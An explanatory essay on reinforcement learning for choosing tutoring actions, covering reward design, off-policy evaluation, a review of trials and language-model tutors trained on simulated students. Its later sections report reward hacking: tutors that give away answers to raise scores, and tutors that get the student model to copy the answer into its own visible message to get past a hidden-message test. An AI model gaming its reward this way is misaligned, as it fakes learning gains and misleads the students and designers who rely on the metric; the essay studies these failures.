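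Azizsoltani and colleagues describe the same two experiments and conclude that inferred rewards outperformed delayed ones in tutoring. The evidence for this is weak, because the two learned policies never ran in the same semester and the only benefit appeared in a comparison of 20 students with 22. Random decisions were also a fairly strong baseline, since they mix worked examples with problem solving, and some researchers recommend alternating the two.

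Jung, Sanz Ausin and colleagues had a better result with a probability tutor in *More, May not the Better*. They used a neural network to infer rewards from the normalised learning gains of earlier students, and their policy outperformed one designed by experts. The two groups received similar numbers of worked examples and problems, so the timing of the examples probably mattered more than their number. But no group had a policy trained on delayed rewards, so the study can't show how much the inferred rewards contributed. In a second study, with the logic tutor, a policy trained on data from both tutors did no better than the experts' policy. The trained policy also used a different algorithm, so the failure is hard to interpret.

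### Deciding by problem, then by step

Another remedy is to shorten the chain of decisions. A tutor that chooses between telling and asking at every step might make 400 choices in a few hours, but only ten or so choices about whole problems. *Hierarchical* reinforcement learning uses one policy for the problems and others for the steps within them.

Zhou, Azizsoltani and colleagues tested this with a probability tutor in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*. For each problem, a top-level policy chose whether the tutor would do every step (a worked example), the student would do every step (ordinary problem solving), or they would share the steps. If they shared, a lower-level policy trained for that problem decided at each step whether to tell the student the step or ask for it. The researchers compared this hierarchical policy with random choices at each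 step and with a "flat" learned policy, which made all its decisions step by step. Both learned policies used the same records of 1,118 students and the same rewards, which a Gaussian process had inferred from learning gains.

The researchers randomly assigned 180 students to the three versions and analysed the results of 128. The scores in the table are adjusted for pre-test differences, because the flat group had started ahead.

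| | Hierarchical | Flat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted post-test score | 77.7 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Steps the tutor told | 22% | 48% | 50% |
| Hours with the tutor | 2.19 | 1.81 | 1.97 |

The hierarchical policy did significantly better than both alternatives, while the flat policy was no better than chance. So inferring immediate rewards wasn't enough to produce a good policy in this course.

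It is less clear that the hierarchy made the difference. The hierarchical policy also used a different learning algorithm from the flat one. Its students did nearly four-fifths of the steps themselves, against about half in the other groups, so they may have learned more because they practised more. Comparing them with students assigned a random 78% of the steps would test this, but the experiment had no such group.

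Adding levels doesn't seem to help by itself. Zhou's *Improving Student Learning Through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Induced Pedagogical Policies* compared random decisions about problems, about steps and about both, and found no overall difference in learning. A hierarchy also assumes that the steps within a problem mostly affect how the student does on that problem. If a question in the second problem helps the student only in the ninth, a policy trained on the second problem alone may miss that benefit.

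### Finding the few decisions that matter

If most of the forty decisions make no difference, the tutor needs to get only a few of them right. A decision is *critical* if the best option has a much higher long-term value than the alternatives. *Pick the Moment* proposes using both short-term and long-term rewards to find these decisions. A tutor can then follow the learned policy for critical decisions and choose at random for the rest.

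The tutor can also leave the other choices to the student. Ju and colleagues describe a system in which students make their own learning decisions and the tutor takes over only when a student fails to make the best choice. This gives students more control and still protects them from the most harmful mistakes, if the tutor has identified those mistakes correctly.

The weak point is that measuring how much a decision matters requires solving much of the credit assignment problem first. If none of the forty random decisions had any effect, chance alone would still make the largest estimated difference about 2.3 points with 1,000 students, more than twice the real one-point effect in the first example. An algorithm that looks for the largest differences will therefore tend to pick decisions whose estimated effects are large by chance, along with the decisions that matter.

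### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Designers can also add rewards during the lesson to guide the algorithm, which is called *reward shaping*. But the algorithm may learn to maximize the added rewards rather than the student's learning. Suppose a tutor gets a bonus equal to any rise in a student's estimated mastery. If the estimate goes from 50 to 58, back to 50 and up to 58 again, the tutor earns 16 points for an improvement of 8. It could earn even more by letting the student forget things and teaching them again.

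In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and the bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and estimated mastery as the potential, the student above produces bonuses of 8, −8 and 8. The potential must be zero once the lesson is over, so the tutor finally loses 58. The total is −50, the starting mastery with a minus sign.

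This happens with any sequence of decisions, because each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything except the starting value cancels:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The tutor can't change where the student started, so it can't increase its total reward by collecting bonuses. In any later state *s*, the bonus lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same.

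The linear algebra scheduler's temporary points work this way, with the number of activities so far as the potential.

But the guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which the algorithm may take a long time to find. A poor potential can even slow the search by making bad decisions look promising at first. Shaping also doesn't reduce the noise in the post-test. An algorithm that computes exact values from a fixed set of records, such as policy iteration, finds the same policy with or without the bonus, so shaping is mainly useful for algorithms that learn by trial and error.

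### Immediate and delayed rewards compared

Scores from earlier parts of a lesson can also serve as immediate rewards. Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, tested this in the logic tutor, which has six levels. The last problem on each level is a quiz without help. Their immediate reward was the change in quiz score from one level to the next, and their delayed reward was the change from level 1 to level 6. Without discounting, the two have the same total for a student who finishes:

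(L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + … + (L₆ − L₅) = L₆ − L₁

The algorithm therefore gets nearly the same information about a student's overall progress, but in five parts instead of one. The researchers trained a policy on each reward, using records of 306 students, and compared both policies with random decisions. They measured the outcome with a later in-class exam, which was not part of either reward. Shen and colleagues also split the students by how quickly they had responded on level 1.

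| Average exam score | Immediate reward | Delayed reward | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 94 students | 87.5 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| Slow responders | 91.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |
| Fast responders | 83.3 | 92.4 | 88.8 |

Across all students, the differences between groups were not significant. Among slow responders, students with the immediate-reward policy did significantly better than those with random decisions (p = 0.01), but students with the delayed-reward policy did not (p = 0.21). Shen and colleagues conclude that immediate rewards work better, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two policies directly, even among slow responders (p = 0.75). Among fast responders, the delayed-reward policy had the higher average, though not significantly.

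The policies differed in more than the timing of their rewards. The algorithm had picked seven facts about the student for one policy and six for the other. The immediate-reward policy mostly recommended worked examples, and the delayed-reward policy mostly recommended problem solving. With so few students, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

The effects on different types of student are also inconsistent. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a learned policy helped the fast responders. In this experiment and the next, learned policies helped the slow ones. In the autumn 2018 study, the students who benefited had been more efficient at the start. Some students may well be more sensitive to these decisions than others, but such reversals would also be likely if researchers had split small groups until a difference appeared. Another experiment, in 2017, found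 no effect in either group, but about 73% of its students had full marks on the exam, which left little room for improvement.

### When an early result can replace a late one

In this experiment even the delayed reward was a stand-in for the exam. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a *surrogate outcome*. They might use blood pressure, for example, to judge a drug meant to prevent strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the final outcome, and the treatment must have no effect on the final outcome except through the surrogate. For a tutor's action *a*, an early result *S* and a later test *Y*, the last condition is

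P(Y | S, a) = P(Y | S)

In other words, students with the same early result should do equally well later, whichever help they received.

A strong correlation between the two results isn't enough. Suppose half of a class solves a practice problem without help, and these students average 70 on the exam, while the rest average 50. A hint that reveals part of the answer then raises the share who solve the problem from 50% to 80%. Based on the correlation, we would expect the hint to raise the average exam score by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, but the average stays at 60 because the hint teaches nothing. Students who solve the problem when given the hint average 62.5 on the exam, while those who solve it without the hint average 70, so the last condition fails.

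A designer can look for such failures by giving help at random and following some students through to the exam. A surrogate that works for current hints may still fail for new ones, because the new hints may raise practice success in a different way. In Atkinson's vocabulary lesson, an extreme case, the methods with the highest accuracy during practice had the worst results a week later.

The choice between early and late rewards therefore depends on how much data there is and how good the early measure is. In the lesson with forty decisions, suppose again that asking is one point better than telling on the post-test, and that the tutor picks whichever option has the higher average in its records. The table gives its chance of picking correctly with three rewards. Asking is also one point better on the good quiz, but telling is one point better on the misleading quiz, perhaps because the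 student can copy what she has just read.

| Students | Post-test | Good quiz | Misleading quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 85% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 100 students, the post-test is barely better than chance, and a good quiz is much more useful. Adding students solves the post-test's problem but, as with helpfulness ratings, it can't correct a misleading quiz. An algorithm that searches through many kinds of help is especially at risk, because it will select whatever raises the quiz score most, even if it raises nothing else. CK-12 compromised by using the longer-term reward only where the data showed a clear advantage. Quiz scores alone can't show whether a quiz is misleading, so at least some students still have to take the later test.

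## Checking a policy before students meet it

A university that trains a teaching policy on last year's records has to decide whether to use it with next year's students. A trial would show whether the policy improves learning, but trials are slow and expensive, and Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) note in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that new ways of teaching frequently turn out no better than the old ones. Knowing in advance which policies are worth a trial would help.

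### Why a model overrates its own policy

The obvious way to check a policy before students meet it is to use the model that produced it. In several studies, Min Chi's group fitted a number of MDPs to the same records, each with a different set of facts about the student, computed the best policy for each, and compared the rewards the MDPs predicted.

Such predictions tend to be too high. Suppose a lesson has ten decisions, each between two equally good options. The records give an estimate of what each option adds to the final score, with a standard error of 1 point. The planning algorithm picks the option with the higher estimate, which is on average 0.56 points too high. Over ten decisions, the model overestimates the final score by an average of 5.6 points.

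More records reduce this error, but they don't help if the model's assumptions are wrong. *PedagoReLearn* (2026) describes a tutor trained on simulated students. In the simulation, steps to mastery fell from 37.33 to 25.25, but the learned policy consisted mostly of quizzes, which goes against what researchers know about making knowledge last. The simulation had no explicit model of forgetting, so it couldn't penalise the tutor for this.

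The model that best predicts students' behaviour doesn't always produce the best teaching policy. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues fitted models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden states to the records of a fractions game. Models with more states better predicted the behaviour of players whose records hadn't been used to fit them. But by a separate estimate, the best policy came from the model with 10 states. The larger models were better at predicting things that didn't matter for teaching. The researchers compare this to a tea-making robot that models the exact temperature of cool water, when all that matters is whether the water has reached 100°C.

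### Reweighting old records

That separate estimate came from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The basic method, *importance sampling*, needs no model of how students learn. It gives more weight to past students who happened to get the teaching that the new policy would have given them, to make up for those who didn't.

Suppose an old tutor chose hints at random, giving hint A with probability 0.8 and hint B with probability 0.2, and 20 out of 100 students got hint B. The new policy always gives hint B. Each student who saw B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else gets 0. If the 20 students gained 6 points on average, the estimated average gain under the new policy is (20 × 5 × 6)/100 = 6 points.

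With a series of decisions, the weights multiply. If μ(a | h) is the probability that the old policy chose action *a* after history *h*, and π(a | h) is the same probability under the new policy, then student *i* has the weight

wᵢ = Π π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

where the product runs over all the decisions made for that student. With *m* students and final results *Rᵢ*, the estimate is

V = (1/m) Σ wᵢRᵢ

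This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many sets of records. For this to hold, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. If the old tutor never asked a question at a certain point, its records can't show what effect a question there would have had. This is one reason researchers often begin with a tutor that chooses at random.

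### One student in 1,024

The method works well for a single decision, and Schmucker and colleagues could use its simplest form for CK-12's hints. Longer sequences are much harder. Suppose the old tutor tossed a coin to choose between telling and asking at each of ten decisions, and the new policy makes a fixed choice at each. A past student matches the new policy on all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A student who matches gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get 0.

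With 1,000 past students, there is a 38% chance that none match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the policy is. If one student matches and scored 70 on the post-test, the estimate is 72. If two students with that score match, the estimate is about 143, although the maximum score is 100.

*Weighted* importance sampling avoids these absurd results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students:

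V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For a fixed policy and a coin-tossing tutor, this is just the average score of the students who match.

| Matching students, averaging 70 | Chance | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0 | None |
| 1 | 37% | 72 | 70 |
| 2 | 18% | 143 | 70 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 215 or more | 70 |

The weighted form varies less, but it is biased when there is little data. With a single record whose weight is above zero, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that student's score, whatever the new policy is. The bias shrinks as the number of records grows. Mandel and colleagues still rejected the weighted form because they considered any bias unattractive when a wrong decision could do harm.

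Neither form of importance sampling solves the shortage of matching students. If scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, a trial of the new policy with 100 students would measure its average score with a standard error of 1.5 points. For the same precision, weighted importance sampling would need about 100,000 old records, and the ordinary form would need about 2.3 million.

The shortage is much less severe if the new policy stays close to the old one, though such a policy also can't improve learning much. Suppose the new policy picks its preferred option 60% of the time instead of always. Every past student then has a weight above zero, and the ordinary form needs only about 1,200 records for the same precision, provided scores are similar under both policies.

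Rewards during the lesson also help. The result of a quiz after the third decision can depend only on the first three decisions, so a student has to match on just those three for her result to count, and one in eight does. Mandel and colleagues use this version, which is still unbiased. This version makes no difference when the only reward is a test at the end.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines importance sampling with a model. It starts from the model's prediction of the reward and uses the matching students to correct errors in that prediction. The estimate is accurate if either the model or the record of how the old policy made its choices is good. With ten decisions, though, the correction still depends on the few students who match.

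Noise causes the most error when researchers compare many policies. The ten decisions can be made in 1,024 fixed sequences. If every sequence led to an average score of 70, the highest ordinary estimate would usually belong to a sequence that five or six students happened to get, and it would be above 350.

### A game where the estimates held up

Mandel and colleagues could use importance sampling because their tutor made only six decisions. It chose the order of concepts in Refraction, a puzzle game in which children split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. Over 500,000 people had played the game, but many online players quit early, and the researchers wanted an order that would keep them playing. At each decision, the tutor picked one of seven concepts, each with two to four levels. Some concepts had to come before others, which left 560 possible orders.

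For about six weeks on BrainPOP, an educational website, the game chose at random among the permitted concepts. About 11,300 players reached the first choice, or about 20 for each possible order, and fewer finished. The reward was one point for every concept completed after the first. Since these points arrived throughout the game, players who quit halfway still provided useful data on the early choices.

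The researchers trained dozens of policies and tested each one on players whose data had not been used to train it. They split the players by date so that each policy was tested on weeks it had not been trained on, because the children who play during a school holiday may differ from those who play in term. They also subtracted the score from choosing at random in the same weeks, so that a policy got no credit for being tested on keener players.

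By these estimates, the order the game's designers had written and playtested did worse than random. The most promising policy adapted to the player, using two numbers the researchers computed from 4,500 measurements of each player's moves and timing. They then tested four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 per policy.

The adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than either random choice or the designers' order. The difference was 0.38 concepts, or about one level of the game. The best fixed order was not significantly better than random choice. All four results fell within the ranges that the researchers had predicted, which were wide. The adaptive policy mostly chose between two fixed orders. Players who did well in the introduction seemed to get halves next, while those who struggled seemed to get a concept about spatial reasoning.

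This is good evidence that off-policy evaluation can find a better policy, and reject one that experts believed in, before new players try either one. It is weaker evidence about learning. The researchers had no post-test because players could leave the game whenever they liked. They argue that finishing a concept takes some mastery, but also note that players can get through most levels by trial and error.

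### Testing a policy against rival models

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill worked on a fractions tutor that had about 150 activities to choose from, and students did dozens of them. Almost no past student would have done the same sequence of activities that a new policy would choose, so the researchers had to use models to predict how well a policy would do. In their first experiment, they used a single model, which overrated an adaptive policy. None of the five policies they tried was significantly better than the others.

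Their answer was the *robust evaluation matrix*. It requires several different models of learning, all fitted to past data. The researchers simulate every candidate policy on every model and put the predicted results in a table. With made-up post-test scores, it might look like this:

| How the model assumes students learn | Current policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills are separate and last | 9.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
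| Skills fade without practice | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Skills build on one another | 8.5 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

Policy A has the highest score in the table, but only under the assumptions it was probably trained on. Policy B beats the current policy whichever model is right, so it is the better candidate for a trial.

The researchers used the method to choose a policy for a second experiment. Students with the simple baseline policy had done about 48 problems on average, while those with the other policies had done 28 or fewer, because the baseline used only a quick type of problem. So the new policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the student had probably mastered. Many of the models predicted that it would beat the baseline. The predicted advantage ranged from 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and was at least one point under most of the models.

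The experiment involved 220 pupils in the fourth and fifth grades. Those with the new policy averaged 7.97 on the post-test and those with the baseline 8.12. Pupils improved on their pre-test scores by 1.55 points with the new policy and by 1.32 with the baseline, but this difference was not significant.

The researchers later found that all the models made the same mistake. Each model used old records to estimate how long a problem would take. The problems recorded as quick were usually ones that students had reached late, after a lot of practice, and they took much longer when the new policy put them first. Agreement between models is therefore reassuring only if the models could have made different mistakes.

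The new pupils also differed from the earlier ones. When the researchers reran their predictions for pupils from one school district, the new policy's advantage was much smaller. Gao, Yang and Chi's *Get a Head Start* describes a related difficulty in university courses, where researchers train a policy entirely on old data and then use it directly on the next semester's students. Different groups of students can do best with different policies, so an accurate estimate for the average student may still lead to a poor choice for many students.

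### How often learned policies win

The two disappointing experiments led the same three researchers to ask how others had fared. In 2019 they published a review of every experiment they could find that compared a learned policy for sequencing instruction with some alternative. Their search ran to December 2018 and produced 34 papers with 41 experiments. In 21 of these, a learned policy did significantly better than all the alternatives. Four more found a benefit only for lower-performing students, and four found that the policy beat some alternatives but not others. Nearly all the rest found no significant difference. (One passage of the review gives the total as 36, a figure that later papers repeat.)

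The success rate depended heavily on what the policy was choosing.

| What the policy chose | Beat every alternative | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items to memorise, such as foreign words | 11 of 14 | 2 found no difference, 1 favoured the alternative |
| Examples that illustrate a concept | 4 | 2 mixed |
| Type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem | 4 of 10 | 4 helped only weaker students |
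| Order of connected topics | None | All mixed or no difference |
| Teaching with another aim, such as saving time | 2 of 2 | |

Atkinson's German vocabulary lesson belongs in the first row, the choice between telling and asking in the third, the fractions tutor in the fourth, and Refraction in the last.

The reviewers' main explanation is that learned policies did best when psychological theory constrained them. Psychologists have studied memory for separate items since the nineteenth century and have good models of how people forget them. They know much less about the best order for teaching fractions, so the algorithm has to learn everything from the data there.

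The best support for this comes from the first row, where the task stays much the same but the theory varies. Both experiments that found no difference used a model in which students never forget. A 1969 experiment tested two learned policies against random order. The policy based on that same simple model was not significantly better than random, but the one based on a more sophisticated model was. A learned policy lost in only one experiment, to an adaptive policy that was built on a better theory of memory and not fitted to any data.

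Comparisons between the rows are less convincing, because the rows differ in much more than theory. Separate words, like those in Atkinson's lesson, are unusually easy to model. Students in the word studies usually didn't know the material beforehand and learned it only during the experiment, often in a single session, so less of the variation in their scores came from other sources. In the studies of connected topics, most students were also learning the same mathematics at school. Only 3 of the 15 classroom experiments found a significant overall advantage for a learned policy, though another 4 found one for weaker students.

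### Weak opponents, small groups and missing failures

A policy can also beat the alternative because the alternative is poor. Of the 23 experiments that compared a learned policy only with random choices or with other learned policies that had no record of success, the reviewers counted 17 (74%) as finding a benefit, overall or for weaker students. Of the 18 experiments with stronger comparisons, they counted 7 (39%).

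This explains part of the pattern in the table. Experiments on types of activity often compared policies with random choice, so their success rate probably overstates how well the policies work. But experiments on teaching concepts often included good hand-written rules in the comparison, and most still found that learned policies beat at least some of the alternatives. For vocabulary, a few learned policies beat sensible study schedules, though the reviewers wanted them tested against the spacing rules in popular flashcard software.

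Small samples make the successes look bigger than they are. Many of the successful experiments reported effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more. With 30 students in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a policy's true effect is 0.2, an experiment of that size will detect it only about 12% of the time, and when it does, the estimate will average about 0.63, about three times the true effect. The much larger trial of the Python tutor in Taipei found an effect of 0.15.

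Experiments with disappointing results may also never reach a journal. One of the two fractions-tutor experiments was unpublished until the reviewers included it. If another 20 failures remain unpublished, the success rate falls from about 51% to 34%. But missing failures are unlikely to explain all of the successes. A useless policy has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a single alternative, so it would take about 840 experiments to produce 21 successes by luck. If researchers raised that chance to 10% by trying several measures and reporting the best, it would still take about 200 experiments, far more than anyone has found.

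We can't tell as easily whether unreported failures distort the comparison between rows. A laboratory experiment on vocabulary takes a few hours, so it is easier to abandon after a poor result than a classroom trial that takes months of work with schools. If researchers did drop more of the vocabulary experiments, the advantage of theory would look larger than it is. That bias wouldn't explain why policies that allowed for forgetting tended to do better than those that didn't.

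Many policies never reach a student. Besides the 34 papers with experiments, the reviewers found 19 that trained policies on real students' data without testing them on anyone, and at least 23 that used only simulated data. This has changed slowly. A 2025 systematic review of 89 papers found that reinforcement learning shows promise for improving learning and engagement, but that the field still has methodological problems and needs larger trials with real users. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) reports that 37 of 80 publications relied on existing datasets or simulated data.

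Riedmann and colleagues also ran a trial that met two of the 2019 reviewers' demands by testing a policy grounded in theory against a strong alternative. They used a reading app for primary schools in which an owl called Uli responds to mistakes. In the expert version, psychologists had fixed the order of Uli's responses, and an earlier study had shown that the app improved reading among children with weak skills. In the new version, an algorithm chose between encouragement, a hint and the solution. It based its choice on factors that educational researchers consider important for feedback, such as the game's difficulty, the number of mistakes and how much the child currently liked the app.

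Over five weeks, 56 children used one version or the other. Both groups read significantly better at the end, with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both. So theory and a real test did not produce a clear win over a well-designed set of rules. But if the groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, and would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one in Taipei.

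## Language-model tutors trained on simulated students

Developers can check a new policy against old records only if some past students got the help it would give. That is possible when a tutor picks from six prepared hints, but a language model writes its own explanations, and practically no past student will have read exactly the same sentences. Training by trial and error also takes many conversations. A typical run of EDUARDO, the newest system in this section, uses about 25,600 in 10 to 12 hours. No school could supply that many in that time, so developers have a second language model play the student.

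### How one model teaches another

The tutor and student models discuss a problem for up to about twenty messages. The student model then attempts a test problem several times, and the tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts, usually adjusted for how the tutor behaved.

The whole conversation gets one reward, so the credit assignment problem arises again. A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), simulates several conversations about the same problem and compares each one's reward with the average. If four conversations get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training makes everything the tutor wrote in the last two more likely and everything it wrote in the first two less likely. If all four get the same reward, the tutor learns nothing from that problem.

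The student model's weights never change. It "learns" only in the sense that it answers better with the conversation in its context than without it. The test is therefore more like an open-book exam than a test of memory, and the results depend heavily on which parts of the conversation the designer lets the student model see.

### Rewarding the next right answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, avoided simulating whole conversations. They took existing maths dialogues and collected four possible versions of the tutor's next message, one from the human tutor and three from language models of different sizes. Each version got the score

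s = λy + (1 − λ)r

where *y* is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct, *r* is a rating of the message's teaching quality between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between them, normally 0.5. A knowledge-tracing model supplied *y*. GPT-4o supplied *r*, using a rubric that covers accuracy, finding the student's mistake, giving a useful hint, withholding the final answer and being encouraging.

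Whenever two versions differed by more than 0.1, the researchers used them as a training pair. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then adjusted a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the better message in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

One of their examples shows what the tutor learned. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has mistaken her $60 of revenue per dozen for profit. The human tutor points out that the strawberries cost money and says to try again. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asks for $50 divided by 2. If we put the rubric ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing them by ten, the scores are:

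| Tutor | Predicted chance of a right reply | Rubric rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.33 | 4 out of 10 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 10 out of 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained tutor | 0.84 | 10 out of 10 | 0.92 |

The rubric doesn't distinguish between the last two, so the trained tutor wins only because its question is easier to answer. A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit any better. Good tutors also break problems into manageable steps, and Scarlatos and colleagues describe most of the learned questions as more demanding than simple arithmetic. But the reward doesn't account for anything after the student's next reply, so it can't distinguish a useful step from a question that is merely easy.

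Across the test set, the predicted chance of a correct student reply averaged 0.65 with the trained tutor, 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with the human tutors. The trained tutor's rubric rating was about the same as GPT-4o's. Two university students who compared 50 sets of messages also preferred the trained tutor, although they hardly agreed with each other about which message would lead to a correct answer.

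No real student used the tutor or took part in the dialogues, in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. The knowledge-tracing model ranks a random correct reply above a random incorrect one 76% of the time in these dialogues, but that measures how well it predicts GPT-3.5, which may make quite different mistakes from a child.

### Solving the same problem afterwards

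Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded the result of the whole conversation. Their system, which later work calls TutorRL, trains a tutor with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 maths problems that the student model, Llama 3.1 8B, solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After the conversation, the student tries the same problem again with everything the tutor wrote still in view. The reward is

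R = (share of attempts that are right) − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation)

The judge is another language model, which checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it helped the way a good teacher would. It judges each question twice, and a single rejection triggers the penalty.

Suppose the student solves a problem 60% of the time after good guidance and 95% of the time after reading the answer. Without a penalty for telling, the tutor's average reward is 0.95 for telling and 0.60 for guiding. A penalty of λ = 0.5 lowers the reward for telling to 0.45, so guiding becomes the better policy. But on a harder problem, where the student succeeds only 20% of the time after guidance, telling still has the higher reward, 0.45 compared with 0.20. A fixed penalty is therefore most likely to fail on the problems where the student most needs teaching.

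| Penalty λ | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations giving away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training for student success alone produced a tutor that gave away the solution nine times out of ten, three times as often as before training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the penalty as a way for designers to choose between student success and good teaching. I think it gives only approximate control, since the tutor trained with λ = 1.0 gave away more solutions than the one trained with λ = 0.75. Separate training runs probably differ by several points by chance.

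The simulated students' extra success at low penalties may not be learning, because if the answer is on the page, they only have to read it to solve the problem again. The apparent trade-off between good teaching and learning may therefore not be real. The researchers acknowledge that a better measure would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned to new problems, and that nobody had tried the tutor with real students.

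### An unseen problem and a hidden teacher

Two of the same researchers later changed the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used a method they named EDUARDO to train tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. The title refers to the problem in educational psychology that too little help leaves students stuck and too much does the work for them.

The student model is again Llama 3.1 8B, but it now takes the test on a problem it hasn't discussed. For each of 8,671 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a variant that changed the numbers or the story but kept the method of solution. If the lesson was about finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might be to find the sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so the student can't pass by repeating the answer from the lesson.

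The student can't see the tutor's messages during the test. The software replaces each of them with the word "hidden" and leaves the student's own messages in place. If the tutor wrote out the method, it is gone. If the student wrote "divide by small primes first, then add them up", she still has that note. (The student model is of course no more a "she" than the tutor is.)

Before training, the student attempts each variant 16 times without help, and the share it gets right is *pre*. After the lesson it makes another 16 attempts, and the share it gets right is *post*. Δ is the normalised learning gain if the score rises, and *post* − *pre* if it falls.

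The reward also depends on two pass-or-fail checks, which the researchers call gates:

R = γΔ if both gates pass and Δ is positive

R = Δ if both gates pass and Δ is zero or negative

R = −0.2 if either gate fails

The factor γ is 1 for short messages and shrinks as the tutor's messages or private reasoning get longer. If every message is twice the allowance of 150 tokens (pieces of words), the reward halves. Suppose the student gets 4 of 16 attempts right before the lesson and 10 afterwards. The gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, and the reward is also 0.5 if the messages are short. If the tutor gives away the solution, the reward is −0.2 no matter how much the student improves.

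A language model judges both gates by majority vote. The tutor fails the correctness gate if it says something false, confirms a wrong step, or leaves a mistake uncorrected at the end. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out so much of the solution that only arithmetic remains. Hints phrased as questions are judged the same way, so asking what you get when you factor out *x* counts as telling the student to factor out *x*.

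This definition is broad, and such figures depend heavily on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their starting model, before they trained it, gave away the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model and 83% for a tutor trained with TutorRL.

### Why the tutor kept telling

Hiding the tutor's words and testing on a new problem might be enough to stop a tutor from giving away solutions. To test this, Macina and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the smallest tutor each time. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's message to the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a dialogue.

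| Version | Gain on unseen problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the unseen problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, handover roughly doubled and the gain barely moved. The difference of 0.02 is well within the margin of error. (The 13% in the third row is misleading. More than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty because it had used up its allowance on private reasoning, and an empty message can't give anything away.)

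The tutor kept giving answers because telling no longer had an advantage over asking questions, but it carried no penalty either. The student model gained about 0.24 whether it worked out a solution or copied one. Suppose the tutor asks questions in one conversation and explains everything in another about the same problem, and both produce a gain of 0.24. EDUARDO's training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares conversations within a group, so it favors neither. The tutor started as a general-purpose model with a strong habit of answering, and nothing in training discouraged it. With the gates, the conversation with questions still earns 0.24 but the one with explanations earns −0.2, so training now discourages telling.

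Tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, even though the student couldn't see the tutor's words during the test. A student can keep the solution by copying it into its own message, which stays visible. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which the correctness gate now rejects. Part of the gain also requires no teaching, because the student can still see its own attempts at the first problem, and these help with the second.

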